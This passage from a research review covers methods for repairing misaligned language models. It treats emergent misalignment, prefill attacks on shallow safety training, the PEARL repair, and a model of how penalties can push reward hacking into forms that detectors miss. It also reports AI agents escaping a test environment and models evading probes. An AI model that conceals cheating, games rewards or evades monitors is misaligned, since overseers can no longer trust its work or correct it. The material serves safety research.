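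One explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its pre-training text, including malicious ones. A malicious character is more likely to write insecure code, so training on such code makes that character more active, which also brings out its other habits. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) found evidence for this by comparing GPT-4o's internal features before and after such training. One feature, which responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, was active in every misaligned model examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed them. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering a single feature in aligned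 models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

The misalignment seemed easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues trained the misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code, and its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. The same amount of correct health advice lowered it to 0.5%. They did not test whether the improvement would last if the model were trained on insecure code again.

### What a known cue makes possible

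He and colleagues knew the cue, so they could repair the hint-following model with targeted data consisting of 1,000 new questions with hints and honest answers.

The insecure-code model has no such cue. It can give bad answers about money, marriage or world government, and nobody can list every topic that might be affected. Secure code corrects the data that caused the problem, but it contains no examples of good advice. The researchers therefore used 500 general questions, such as how to report tax fraud, with answers by Claude Opus 4.6. These worked better than the same number of examples from HH-RLHF or PKU-SafeRLHF. GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, scored answers from 0 to 100, and those below 30 counted as misaligned.

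### Safety training that affects only the first few words

Both repairs have a weakness that Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) describe in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. In the barking dog example, "Poison" had a probability of 0.10 as the first word, "it" had 0.60 after that, and the end marker then had 0.50. Suppose training lowers "Poison" to 0.001 and changes nothing else. The probability of the whole answer drops from 3% to 0.03%. But if an answer does begin with "Poison", the model still adds "it" and stops 30% of the time, as before.

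Qi and colleagues showed this by choosing the first words of the model's answers. The base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests. When they made each answer begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The safety-trained chat version normally gave no harmful answers, but when they supplied the first five tokens of one, it continued harmfully 42.1% of the time, rising to 57.0% with 40 tokens.

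Ordinary training data rarely teach a model to recover from a harmful opening, because people don't naturally write answers that begin with bomb-making instructions and then refuse. In RL, a model that refuses from the first word almost never samples such an opening, so training rarely penalises it for continuing one harmfully.

Qi and colleagues therefore wrote recovery examples, which start partway into a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. They trained the chat model on 256 of these, mixed with ordinary instructions. The success rate of the five-token attack fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and the model's score on a general helpfulness test fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

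Shallow training also helps explain why fine-tuning removes refusals so quickly. Fine-tuning the original chat model on 100 harmful answers raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates, and the probabilities of the first few tokens changed most. Recovery examples slowed this damage but didn't prevent it.

They also tried a training loss that limits how much fine-tuning changes the first five tokens of a response. Training on 100 harmful answers raised the rate to 4.6% with this loss, compared with 88.9% with the standard loss. Fine-tuning on conversation summaries raised it to 3.2% instead of 23.4%, and the summaries were almost as good. This loss helps a company that wants to keep a model's refusals, but an attacker with the weights can use the standard loss instead.

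In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (AAAI 2026), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues propose a different reason why later tokens change so little. They argue that early tokens influence everything after them, so the weights that control early tokens receive a stronger training signal. To repair this, they find tokens in harmful answers that the base model still favours more than the safety-trained model does, and train the safety-trained model to give them lower scores. This lowers the success rate of attacks that supply the start of a harmful answer from 90.1% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% for Qwen2.5-7B. Scores on general exams hardly change.

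The evidence for their explanation is weaker than the evidence for the repair. Each model's probabilities add up to one, so wherever the two models differ, the base model must give some tokens a higher probability, and most of those tokens were punctuation and formatting. On Llama-2, recovery examples also did nearly as well as the new method, with a success rate of 0.8% compared with 0.5%, as we would expect if the main problem is a lack of training examples that start badly. The choice and order of the data can matter too. According to *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, a staged version of preference training suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO at positions 20 to 100.

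### PEARL: rewarding recovery from a bad start

Recovery examples teach a model to imitate one fixed correction. He and colleagues instead let the model find its own way back and reward it when it succeeds. Their method, Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (PEARL), is a version of GRPO, the RL algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. It works as follows:

1. Sample 50 answers to each repair prompt from the misbehaving model, and save those that the detector flags.
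2. Give each prompt three starting points. One is the prompt alone. For the other two, add the beginning of a saved bad answer, cut off at a random place.
3. Have the model under repair continue several times from each starting point, and score only the new text.
4. Compare each score with the others from the same starting point, and update the model.

Let $x$ be the prompt, $s$ the supplied beginning (empty for the prompt alone) and $y$ the model's continuation. PEARL maximises

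$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x, s)}{p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x, s)}\, A_s(y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}), \qquad A_s(y) = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \mu_s}{\sigma_s},\, -2,\, 2\right).$$

$p_{\text{old}}$ is the model that produced the samples, and $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards from one starting point. The advantage $A_s$ measures how much better a continuation is than the others from the same starting point, and is clipped to between −2 and 2. At the beginning of an update, the ratio equals one and the first term has the same gradient as ordinary RL, with $A_s$ in place of $r - b$. The supplied beginning does not contribute to the gradient, so the model does not learn to imitate it. The second term is the usual KL penalty, with $\beta$ set to zero in the hint experiments.

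Suppose a question asks how psychologists can keep participants from worrying that someone is judging them. The correct option is D, field experiments, and the hint names E. The saved bad answer reasons sensibly at first, then notices the hint and decides to follow it. The model continues four times from each start and gets +1 for answering D and −1 for answering E. The results might look like this:

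| Starting point | Rewards | Mean | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | +1, +1, +1, −1 | 0.5 | 0.58 three times, −1.73 |
| 40 tokens in, before the answer mentions the hint | +1, +1, +1, +1 | 1 | None, because all the rewards are equal |
| 120 tokens in, just after the decision to follow the hint | −1, −1, −1, +1 | −0.5 | −0.58 three times, +1.73 |

In the last row, three continuations follow the decision and answer E. The fourth returns to the question, reasons that people feel less judged when nobody has told them they are in an experiment, and answers D. Its advantage is 1.73, three times that of a correct answer from the prompt alone. If PEARL compared all 12 rewards together, every correct answer would get the same advantage, 0.71, however hard it was to reach.

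PEARL discards continuations that end in a wrong answer other than the planted one, while the plain GRPO baseline gives them a reward of −0.2. In a group with three planted answers and one other wrong answer, that wrong answer would have an advantage of +1.73, and the model would learn to guess.

### Hint-following after repair and further training

The table shows the results for gpt-oss-20b, averaged over three training runs for each repair. The cheating examples in the fifth column are the ones used to create the model organism. The reasoning examples in the last column are harmless maths and coding problems.

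| Model | Correct without hint | Correct with hint | Exploit rate | Exploit rate after 2,000 cheating examples | Exploit rate after 6,000 reasoning examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 57.5% | 43.0% | 26.1% | – | – |
| Before repair | 45.5% | 14.0% | 70.3% | – | – |
| Gradient ascent | 56.8% | 31.8% | 44.7% | – | – |
| SFT | 57.2% | 51.1% | 5.9% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| SFT from bad starts | 56.8% | 48.5% | 8.4% | 35.4% | – |
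| GRPO | 56.1% | 50.8% | 6.6% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 58.7% | 55.4% | 2.0% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

Gradient ascent did worst. It made 500 cheating answers less likely while training on ordinary questions to preserve the model's abilities, but it included no examples of correct answers to questions that contained a hint. The other methods all supplied or rewarded such answers.

PEARL had the lowest exploit rate and the highest accuracy. The difference between 2.0% and 5.9% is only four or five questions per run, but PEARL also did better after both kinds of further training. Even after training on 2,000 cheating examples, its exploit rate was lower than the untouched model's.

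Harmless training roughly doubled the exploit rate for SFT, GRPO and PEARL. PEARL's advantage in the last column therefore comes from its lower starting rate and doesn't show that its repair decays more slowly in relative terms. After the cheating examples, PEARL's exploit rate rose by 20 percentage points, compared with 30 for SFT and GRPO.

Some of PEARL's advantage over GRPO could also come from extra sampling, since PEARL used up to 12 continuations per prompt and GRPO used four. With eight continuations, GRPO's exploit rate after 2,000 cheating examples was over 20%, which may be close to PEARL's 21.8%. SFT from the same bad starts, with a fixed correction, did no better than ordinary SFT, so the bad starts alone don't explain PEARL's results.

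He and colleagues also checked whether the repaired models still reasoned towards the planted answer before giving the correct one. The unrepaired model did this in 33% of its correct answers. After each repair, the figure was 7% or less, though the test used only 30 questions. Training on the 2,000 cheating examples with a learning rate five times higher substantially weakened every repair, and anyone who has the weights can choose that rate.

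### Qwen3-4B: a collapse and an exception

On the smaller Qwen3-4B, plain GRPO failed: the exploit rate was 71.9% before the repair and 74.8% after it, and accuracy without hints fell from 46.8% to 25.1%. He and colleagues explain that the model cheated so consistently that its samples offered little contrast to learn from. The reward of −0.2 for other wrong answers may have made this worse. One pass of SFT before GRPO prevented the collapse and lowered the exploit rate to 1.3%, but accuracy without hints was only 40.8%. PEARL needed no SFT and reached an exploit rate of 1.6% with 49.7% accuracy. The untouched model had scored 53.8%, so none of the repairs fully restored accuracy.

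The exploit rate isn't enough by itself to judge a method. Gradient ascent had the lowest rate on Qwen3-4B, 0.6%, but the model could hardly answer questions with hints afterward, getting only 0.7% of them right.

SFT suppressed cheating for longer than PEARL did on this model. After 500 cheating examples, both had exploit rates of about 7.5%, but after 2,000, SFT's rate was much lower than PEARL's. The researchers attribute this to repair data that directly targeted the hints, although the same data gave SFT no such advantage on gpt-oss-20b.

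Training on harmless reasoning examples brought the exploit rates close together, at 4.0% for PEARL, 4.5% for SFT and 5.2% for GRPO. It also repaired the collapsed GRPO model far better than GRPO had, doubling its accuracy without hints to 50.8%.

### The insecure-code model after repair

The next table gives the share of misaligned answers to eight open-ended questions, again for gpt-oss-20b. The last column shows the share after another 18,000 insecure-code training examples, or three passes through the original 6,000. In this table, GRPO and PEARL both began with one pass of SFT.

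| Repair | After repair | After 18,000 insecure-code examples |
|---|---|---|
| None (untouched model) | 1.45% | 26.52% |
| SFT | 3.83% | 14.82% |
| SFT from bad starts | 1.56% | 12.54% |
| SFT on secure code | 4.58% | 16.84% |
| Gradient ascent on insecure code | 4.28% | 14.09% |
| GRPO | 3.15% | 6.28% |
| PEARL | 1.02% | 1.67% |

All these methods greatly reduced misalignment from its original 29.5%. They also left the model harder to corrupt than the one OpenAI had released, which reached 26.52% when trained on the same insecure code. Training on secure code worked quickly, as it had for GPT-4o, but misalignment returned to 16.84% when the model was trained on the insecure code again.

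Gradient ascent worked reasonably well here when the researchers applied it to the insecure code, but applying it to the model's own misaligned answers raised the rate to 32.11%, higher than before the repair.

The first column exaggerates PEARL's advantage over GRPO, because starting with SFT made both methods worse. Without SFT, the rate of misaligned answers was 0.25% for GRPO and 0.13% for PEARL, or two answers and one answer out of 800.

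The difference in durability is more convincing. Without the initial SFT, training on 18,000 insecure-code examples raised GRPO's rate to 3.22%, while PEARL's was 0.12%. PEARL had used 24 continuations per prompt and GRPO only eight, but when GRPO also used 24, its rate after the insecure-code training was still 1.50%. More sampling accounts for a little over half of the gap, and the bad starts probably explain much of the rest. Training on harmless reasoning examples did not bring the misalignment back for any method tested.

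GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and judged the results, so PEARL could have just trained the model to score well with that judge. He et al. also had three other models grade the answers. After the 18,000 examples, these judges rated between 0.13% and 0.50% of PEARL's answers as misaligned, compared with 13% to 17% for SFT. On 48 other questions not used in the repair, PEARL's rate of misaligned answers rose only from 1.6% to 2.0%.

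The repair somewhat lowered scores on multiple-choice questions. Without hints, the PEARL model scored 53.3% and the untouched model 55.2%. With misleading hints, they scored 33.9% and 39.8%. These differences are hard to interpret precisely because the untouched model's results vary between the two experiments. It followed hints 26.1% of the time in the first and 32.6% in the second, apparently on the same questions.

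The study doesn't test for over-refusal, even though its judge gives any clear refusal a score of 80 out of 100, which makes refusing a fairly safe way to earn a reward. PEARL's average score of about 89 shows that the model doesn't refuse everything, but it could still refuse some harmless requests.

### Misbehaviour hidden behind a cue

A repaired model can also look safe because the test questions don't resemble the data that caused the problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The resulting model gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python strings, 0.41% were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that prompt. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers in this format.

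That is still a low rate, but the effect was much stronger when they mixed insecure code and harmless conversation in one dataset. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o's rate was below 0.4% on ordinary questions and 22.3% with the Python format. Insecure code that the user had asked for seemed harmless in the original experiments, but it had a hidden effect on GPT-4.1, which gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question mentioned preparing class materials.

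*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study led by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic, is the best-known earlier example. Models trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared kept doing so after safety training. Dubiński and colleagues add that a model can learn a trigger from the format of its training data, without anyone planting it. The hint experiments are more hopeful, since training aimed at a known cue can suppress most of the behaviour.

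He et al. do not report testing their repaired insecure-code models on questions in a code format. PEARL's low rates therefore apply only to ordinary questions, and a model with a 1% rate on those could have a higher rate when someone uses it for programming.

### From planted behaviour to behaviour that arises by itself

A planted failure usually comes from brief training on a single dataset. A failure that develops during ordinary training may have many sources and affect more of the model's behaviour, so it could be harder to suppress. But hint-following is partly natural. The untouched gpt-oss-20b followed hints 26.1% of the time, and PEARL reduced the trained model's rate to 2.0%, so it must have suppressed most of the original tendency along with the planted one. Repairing the untouched model would better test whether a natural failure can be suppressed.

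The insecure-code model is harder to relate to natural failures. Vetter and colleagues found that training on human-written documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training on artificial questions and answers based on those documents did. Wang and colleagues found that models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but did not develop broad misalignment. A repair that works against the exaggerated villainy of an insecure-code model might work less well against these subtler habits, which would also be harder for a judge model to detect.

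PEARL is harder to use when failures are rare, because it needs bad answers to start from. With the insecure-code model, 50 samples per prompt gave an average of six usable bad answers, and 96% of prompts had at least one. If a model misbehaved only once in 10,000 answers, 50 samples would find a bad answer for about one prompt in 200. Anyone repairing it would need another way to produce bad answers, such as the proposal model in RePULSe. Those answers would come from a different model and might not match the ways the model under repair goes wrong.

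## When a penalty on detected misbehaviour removes it

The judge that supplied PEARL's rewards also scored the finished model, so He and colleagues had three other judges check the results. Any repair that trains against a detector needs this kind of check, because a drop in flagged outputs may mean that the misbehaviour has become rarer or that the detector has become worse at recognising it.

In *Fixed or just hidden?*, Hochberg (2026) uses a mathematical model to work out when a penalty removes misbehaviour and when it only hides it. Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist, treats training as a form of selection. A penalty acts only on misbehaviour the detector recognises, so other forms can spread, much as resistant bacteria spread when doctors use an antibiotic widely.

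The misbehaviour here is reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the intended task. A coding agent does this if it writes a program that passes the automatic tests without solving the problem.

### Four actions and their payoffs

In the mathematical model, an agent trains by RL on many tasks, some of which no honest method can solve. Completing a task earns a reward of 1, and the agent can do one of four things:

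- Work honestly. This costs $e$ on a solvable task. On an unsolvable one, the agent gives up, which costs and earns nothing.
- Cheat overtly. This costs $k$, and the detector catches it with probability $d_O$.
- Cheat in a concealed way. This costs a further $c$, and the detector catches it with a lower probability, $d_K$. "Concealed" means only that the detector catches it less often, for whatever reason.
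- Report that the task can't be solved. This earns nothing unless the developer decides to pay for it.

The agent can't always tell which tasks are solvable, so let $w$ be the probability it assigns to a task being unsolvable. Suppose that cheating reduces its net reward by 0.05, concealing the cheating by a further 0.05, and honest work by 0.3. Suppose also that the detector catches 90% of overt cheating and 50% of concealed cheating. These numbers are invented, and none of the experiments that Hochberg reviews measured the real values. The penalty takes away the reward whenever the detector flags cheating.

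| Action | Payoff before the penalty | Payoff under the penalty | Example before | Example under the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | $(1-w)(1-e)$ | $(1-w)(1-e)$ | $0.70(1-w)$ | $0.70(1-w)$ |
| Overt cheating | $1-k$ | $1-d_O-k$ | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Concealed cheating | $1-c-k$ | $1-d_K-c-k$ | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Report | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training changes how often the agent takes each action according to the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection:

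$$\frac{dy_a}{dt} = s\lambda\, y_a\,(u_a - \bar u).$$

Here $y_a$ is the frequency of action $a$, $u_a$ is its payoff, $\bar u$ is the average payoff across the agent's actions, $s$ is the speed of learning, and $\lambda$ is the share of tasks about which the agent has the same belief $w$. An action with an above-average payoff becomes more common, so the action with the highest payoff eventually replaces the others, provided the agent sometimes tried it at the start. Before the penalty, overt cheating on every task has the highest payoff.

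### Where the penalty works

Under the penalty, concealing the cheating costs 0.05 but avoids an expected loss of 0.40. The agent therefore prefers concealed cheating to overt cheating, as it does whenever $d_O - d_K > c$. Honest work still beats both if

$$0.70(1-w) > 0.40, \qquad \text{that is, if } w < 1 - \frac{0.40}{0.70} \approx 0.43.$$

The penalty deters cheating when the agent is sure it can solve the task, because honest work then has an expected reward of 0.70. If the task has an even chance of being unsolvable, that figure falls to 0.35, which is less than the expected reward for concealed cheating.

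If 30% of tasks are unsolvable, an agent that can recognise them cheats on those and works honestly on the rest. An agent that can't tell tasks apart assigns $w = 0.3$ to each one and works honestly on all of them. If half the tasks were unsolvable, this second agent would cheat on every task, including the solvable ones.

Developers do give agents tasks that look impossible. In the ExploitGym benchmark, agents must exploit flaws in software, and before July 2026, 198 of its 898 tasks remained unsolved by any OpenAI model. That month, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, where they searched for solutions. Of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board, 93% were among those 198. The incident fits the idea that cheating concentrates on tasks that seem to have no honest solution, but, as Hochberg notes, it does not show that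 a penalty had selected for concealment.

On a task that the agent knows to be unsolvable, the only alternative to cheating is to give up and earn nothing. Concealed cheating then has to pay less than zero, which requires

$$d_K > 1 - c - k = 0.90.$$

The detector would have to catch more than 90% of concealed cheating instead of 50%. It would also have to catch more than 95% of overt cheating, because overt cheating still yields 0.05 when 90% of it is caught.

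A developer could combine several detectors. If four detectors each catch half of concealed cheating, independently of one another, together they catch $1 - 0.5^4$, or 94%, of it. But detectors often share weaknesses. If they all miss the same 20% of cases, together they can catch at most 80%, however many there are.

A heavier penalty can also help. If the agent is fined $\varphi$ and loses the reward when its cheating is flagged, its expected return from concealed cheating is $0.40 - 0.5\varphi$, so a fine above 0.8 deters it even on unsolvable tasks. In Hochberg's example, where the detector catches only 10% of concealed cheating, the fine must exceed 8.7 times the reward. A fine works only if the detector flags concealed cheating more often than it wrongly flags honest behaviour. To set the fine correctly, the developer has to know $d_K$, which they can't learn from the detector's flags.

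### Weak penalties and short training runs

A partial penalty can be worse than a full one. Suppose the developer penalises only a share $p$ of the cheating that the detector flags. The reward is then $0.95 - 0.9p$ for overt cheating and $0.90 - 0.5p$ for concealed cheating. If $p$ is below 12.5%, overt cheating earns the most reward on every task. Between 12.5% and 40%, concealed cheating earns the most, even on tasks that the agent can identify as solvable. Honest work earns the most on those tasks only when $p$ is above 40%.

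*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) provides some experimental support for the lower end of this range. It set the weight of the penalty at half, one or two times the reward for a correct solution. Light penalties and detectors that missed many cases didn't reduce reward hacking at all. The model learned to cheat despite them, without first learning to evade the detector. Stronger penalties suppressed hacking better, with a correlation of −0.65 between the strength of the penalty signal and the amount of hacking. The study also tried screening, in which flagged samples do not contribute to training. Screening brought no benefit with judge models as detectors, and some undetected hacking remained with probes. This is what we would expect from Hochberg's argument, because undetected cheating keeps its reward under screening too.

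The replicator equation also predicts how long a penalty appears to work. If overt cheating is at first $R$ times as common as concealed cheating on unsolvable tasks, and a share $q$ of tasks is unsolvable, concealed cheating overtakes it after a time

$$\tau = \frac{\ln R}{s\,q\,(d_O - d_K - c)}.$$

Because of the logarithm, a starting ratio of 10,000 takes only twice as long as a ratio of 100. When Hochberg replaced the equation with a small neural network trained by a standard RL algorithm, rarity mattered much more. Concealed cheating took over after a median of 250 updates when it began at about 1% of actions, but after 18,450 when it began at about 0.1%. In 7 of the 20 runs at 0.1%, it had not taken over by update 20,000. A short repair may therefore end before concealment has spread, so a good result after one is weak evidence about a longer repair.

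### Removing the reward for cheating

A developer can repair the task so that cheating earns no reward, instead of penalising the cheating it detects. In the coding example, the developer might stop the agent from editing the test files and score its program on tests the agent has never seen. The reward is then −0.05 for overt cheating and −0.10 for concealed cheating, whether or not the detector flags it. Honest work never earns less than zero, so both kinds of cheating earn less than honest work, and concealed cheating earns the least.

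*Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that a reasoning model discovered two ways to cheat during training at OpenAI, both of which worked in nearly all of its coding environments. Each time, the detector showed staff what to fix, they fixed the bugs that made the cheat possible, and the rate of cheating plummeted.

Some repairs in earlier sections resemble this one. In the hint experiments, the reward depended on which option the model chose, so a model that followed the hint lost the reward no matter how it explained its answer. Retraining OLMo 2 without the harmful preference pairs also removed a reward for complying.

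This approach is limited because developers can repair only the flaws they find. Any cheating their detector misses still earns reward, so repairs can also favour undetected cheating. Developers also need a way to check the task itself. Hidden tests can check a program, but often only a classifier or judge can determine whether an answer to a user is harmful, and then there is no separate bug to fix.

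### Paying for honest reports

A developer can also keep the penalty and pay the agent $r$ for reporting that a task can't be solved. To discourage false reports, the developer checks a share $\sigma$ of them and pays nothing for those that turn out to be false. A report then pays

$$r\,[1 - \sigma(1-w)].$$

In the example, $r$ must be more than 0.40, or concealed cheating will always pay better. Suppose it is 0.5. The best action then depends on how many reports the developer checks:

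| Share of reports checked | Honest work pays best | Concealed cheating pays best | Reporting pays best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $w$ below 0.33 | never | $w$ above 0.33 |
| 35% | $w$ below 0.43 | never | $w$ above 0.43 |
| 50% | $w$ below 0.43 | $w$ from 0.43 to 0.60 | $w$ above 0.60 |

Checking more reports can lead to more cheating. An agent that reports a task in good faith may be wrong, and frequent checks make honest reporting risky enough that cheating looks better on uncertain tasks. With too few checks, the agent gives up on tasks it could probably have solved. Checking 35% of reports limits both problems as far as possible, but finding this figure again requires knowing how much concealed cheating the detector misses.

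The order of training may also matter. Hochberg simulated a single small network that handled both solvable and unsolvable tasks. When the penalty and the reward for reports started together, the network was still concealing its cheating on unsolvable tasks after 8,000 updates in 50 of 100 runs. With Adam, an optimiser common in language-model training, this happened in all 50 runs. When the reward was in place before the penalty, the network ended up reporting honestly in 98 of 100 runs. Starting both together probably fails because most tasks are solvable, and training on those teaches the network that reporting earns less reward than doing the work. The network then reports too rarely on unsolvable tasks to learn that reporting would be rewarded there.

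OpenAI has chosen a version of this approach. According to Hochberg, it responded to the July incident by expanding its automatic graders to also reward an agent for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

### A second detector kept out of training

The agent in the earlier example recognises the 30% of tasks that are unsolvable. Before the penalty, it cheats overtly on every task, and the detector flags 90% of them. Afterwards, it cheats on 30% of tasks, and the detector catches half of that cheating, so it flags 15% of tasks. A developer who assumes that the detector still catches 90% of cheating will estimate that the agent cheats on about 17% of tasks, which is just over half the true rate.

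Now suppose the developer has a second detector that plays no part in training or in choosing between versions of the model, and that catches 80% of concealed cheating. It flags 24% of tasks. In general, the expected difference between the two detectors is

$$(d'_K - d_K)\,\kappa,$$

where $d'_K$ is the second detector's catch rate for concealed cheating and $\kappa$ is the share of tasks on which it occurs. In the example this is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percentage points. If the penalty had really removed the cheating, the difference would be zero. Hochberg calls this the divergence test.

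When both detectors examine the same tasks, about 115 tasks give an 80% chance of finding this difference at the 5% significance level. If concealed cheating occurred on only 3% of tasks, the developer would need about 1,150. Comparing the detectors separately on easy and hard tasks should also show where the cheating is, since the mathematical model predicts cheating only where the agent doubts it can succeed.

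The test works only if the second detector catches concealed cheating more often than the first, catches overt cheating equally often, and has a similar rate of false alarms. If the second detector wrongly flagged 10% of honest work and the first only 1%, they would differ by the same 9 points even with no cheating. The developer therefore has to calibrate both on examples whose true status is known from another source.

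Even with good calibration, agreement between the detectors proves little. Hochberg cites experiments in which models trained against one probe also went undetected by some probes not used in training. An agent that recognises when it is being tested could also invalidate the comparison. A second detector is most useful if it relies on different evidence, such as hidden tests instead of the model's written reasoning. The extra judges for PEARL amount to an informal version of this test, but they are all language models reading the same answers, so they could share blind spots.

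### The reanalysis of 266 training runs

Hochberg had no data from a second, independent detector, but public results from *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a 2026 study by Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, allow a related check. The researchers trained open-weight models on coding problems, rewarded them for passing one visible test, and withheld the other tests. A higher score from a deception probe lowered the reward.

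The main reanalysis covers 266 runs with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT. The runs differ in the data used to build the probe, the size of the probe penalty and the strength of the KL penalty. For each run, Hochberg subtracted the percentage of programs that passed all the tests from the percentage that passed the visible one. A large gap means many programs passed the visible test without solving the problem. Ordinary programming errors can also produce a gap, so a large gap does not prove deliberate cheating.

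The researchers computed two probe scores for each run. For the first, they ran the probe on the trained model's own activations. Training changes those activations, with or without a probe penalty, so the probe may no longer be accurate on them. For the second, they fed the trained model's text through a frozen copy of the original model and applied the same probe to that copy's activations. Anyone repairing an open-weight model can compute the second score, since the original weights remain available.

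Hochberg kept the runs that scored 0.1 or less, first on the trained model and then on both:

| Runs | Number | Gap above 10 points | Gap above 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 266 | 150 (56%) | 90 (34%) |
| Low score on the trained model | 119 | 75 (63%) | 47 (39%) |
| Low score on both models | 67 | 33 (49%) | 19 (28%) |

A low score on the trained model, the first check, did not indicate good behaviour. Gaps above 10 points were slightly more common among runs that passed this check than among all runs. The second check, which used the frozen copy, caught 42 of the 75 runs with such gaps that had passed the first. The remaining 33 made up almost half of the 67 runs that passed both checks.

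The cut-off of 0.1 makes the probes look worse than they are. For two of the three kinds of probe, it is below the scores of runs with the strongest KL penalty. Those runs all had small gaps, so the checks rejected many of the best runs. Hochberg also tried separate cut-offs for each model and probe, based on the scores of those runs, and applied them to the other 212 runs. Of the 90 runs with gaps above 30 points, 74 passed the first check, but only 21 passed both. The frozen copy was much more useful with these cut-offs, though still not reliable enough to approve a repair on its own.

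The same data also count in favour of penalties. Large gaps became rarer as the penalty increased:

| Probe penalty | Runs | Gap above 10 points | Gap above 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 76% | 72% |
| 1 | 86 | 67% | 53% |
| 3 | 90 | 59% | 34% |
| 10 | 90 | 43% | 14% |

The smaller gaps don't seem to come mainly from models getting worse at passing the visible test, though that can also shrink a gap. Hochberg compared 176 pairs of runs that differed only by one step in the penalty. In 58 pairs, the run with the higher penalty had a gap at least five points smaller, and in 56 of those it also had a higher share of programs that passed every test.

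Keeping the fine-tuned model close to the original with a KL penalty mattered even more. All 60 runs with the strongest KL penalty had gaps below 10 points, including those with no probe penalty. Of the 67 runs that passed both checks, 33 had large gaps, and all 33 had weak KL penalties.

These results don't directly test a repair. The probe penalty applied from the start of each run, whereas a repair starts with a model that already misbehaves. The results also can't confirm the mathematical model, since they don't measure costs, beliefs or detection rates.

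### Should developers train on a detector's verdicts?

The case for penalising detected misbehaviour rests partly on gains early in training. In an experiment that OpenAI reported in 2025, GPT-4o read a model's written reasoning, and the model got a lower reward whenever GPT-4o flagged that reasoning. The penalised model solved more tasks honestly and cheated less than a model trained without the penalty, but almost all of its remaining cheating went undetected. GPT-4o saw only the reasoning, not the model's actions, so a detector with more evidence might have caught more.

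Better detectors seem to help. Hochberg reviews nine experiments that trained or selected systems against detected misbehaviour. In three, the misbehaviour became harder to detect instead of going away. The other six compared different conditions and had mixed outcomes. Cundy and Gleave found that models trained with a less accurate lie detector deceived in more than 85% of responses, while those trained with a more accurate one, or held closer to the original model, answered honestly. In an Anthropic study, penalising reward hacks with a classifier during training prevented both the hacks and the broader misalignment that otherwise developed from them. Those hacks were easy to detect, so $d_K$ was probably not much of a problem.

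The argument against penalties is that a developer may not notice when the gains end. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that light pressure on a model's reasoning can make the model more capable and better aligned, but advised against strong pressure because it is hard to tell in practice when a model has begun to hide its intent. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes layers of monitoring that range from activation probes to human responders, and includes a section on monitoring agents without encouraging evasion. According to Hochberg, OpenAI keeps flagged samples in the training data with their rewards unchanged, to avoid selecting for concealment. As a result, training may continue to reward misbehaviour that OpenAI has already detected. OpenAI hasn't ruled out penalties altogether, though. If its expanded graders lower the reward for misbehaviour they detect,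 they impose the kind of penalty Hochberg analyses.

The effect of even a small amount of accidental pressure is hard to assess afterwards. OpenAI discovered that it had unintentionally graded some models' reasoning during RL, and found no clear loss in its ability to monitor them. Redwood Research argues in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that the public evidence does not rule out subtler harm. A rare sign of misalignment could disappear from a model's reasoning without changing the overall monitorability score. It adds that OpenAI's staff may have read enough of the reasoning to know that this did not happen.

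A group that publishes a repaired open-weight model has less to lose than OpenAI does by training against one detector, as long as it keeps a different one for the final test. OpenAI monitors its own agents while they work, so training that made its detectors unreliable would weaken its ongoing monitoring. A group that releases weights can't monitor the downloaded copies anyway.

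## Ten alignment failures repaired by automated researchers

In all the cases so far, people decided how to train the model. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) let AI agents decide. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model from Anthropic, and repaired open-weight models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each search for a training method targeted one of ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, such as deception or compliance with jailbreaks.

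### How the agents search

Four agents first survey the published research on a failure. Five others then look for a repair in parallel, for up to 48 hours. Each of the five repeats these steps:

1. Read the survey and the results of earlier attempts, search the web, and choose a method.
2. Write the code and a short paper that describes the method but contains no results.
3. Submit both to another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, which checks them against the rules.
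4. Train the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. Send the trained weights to a separate program, which tests the model and posts its scores for all five agents to see.

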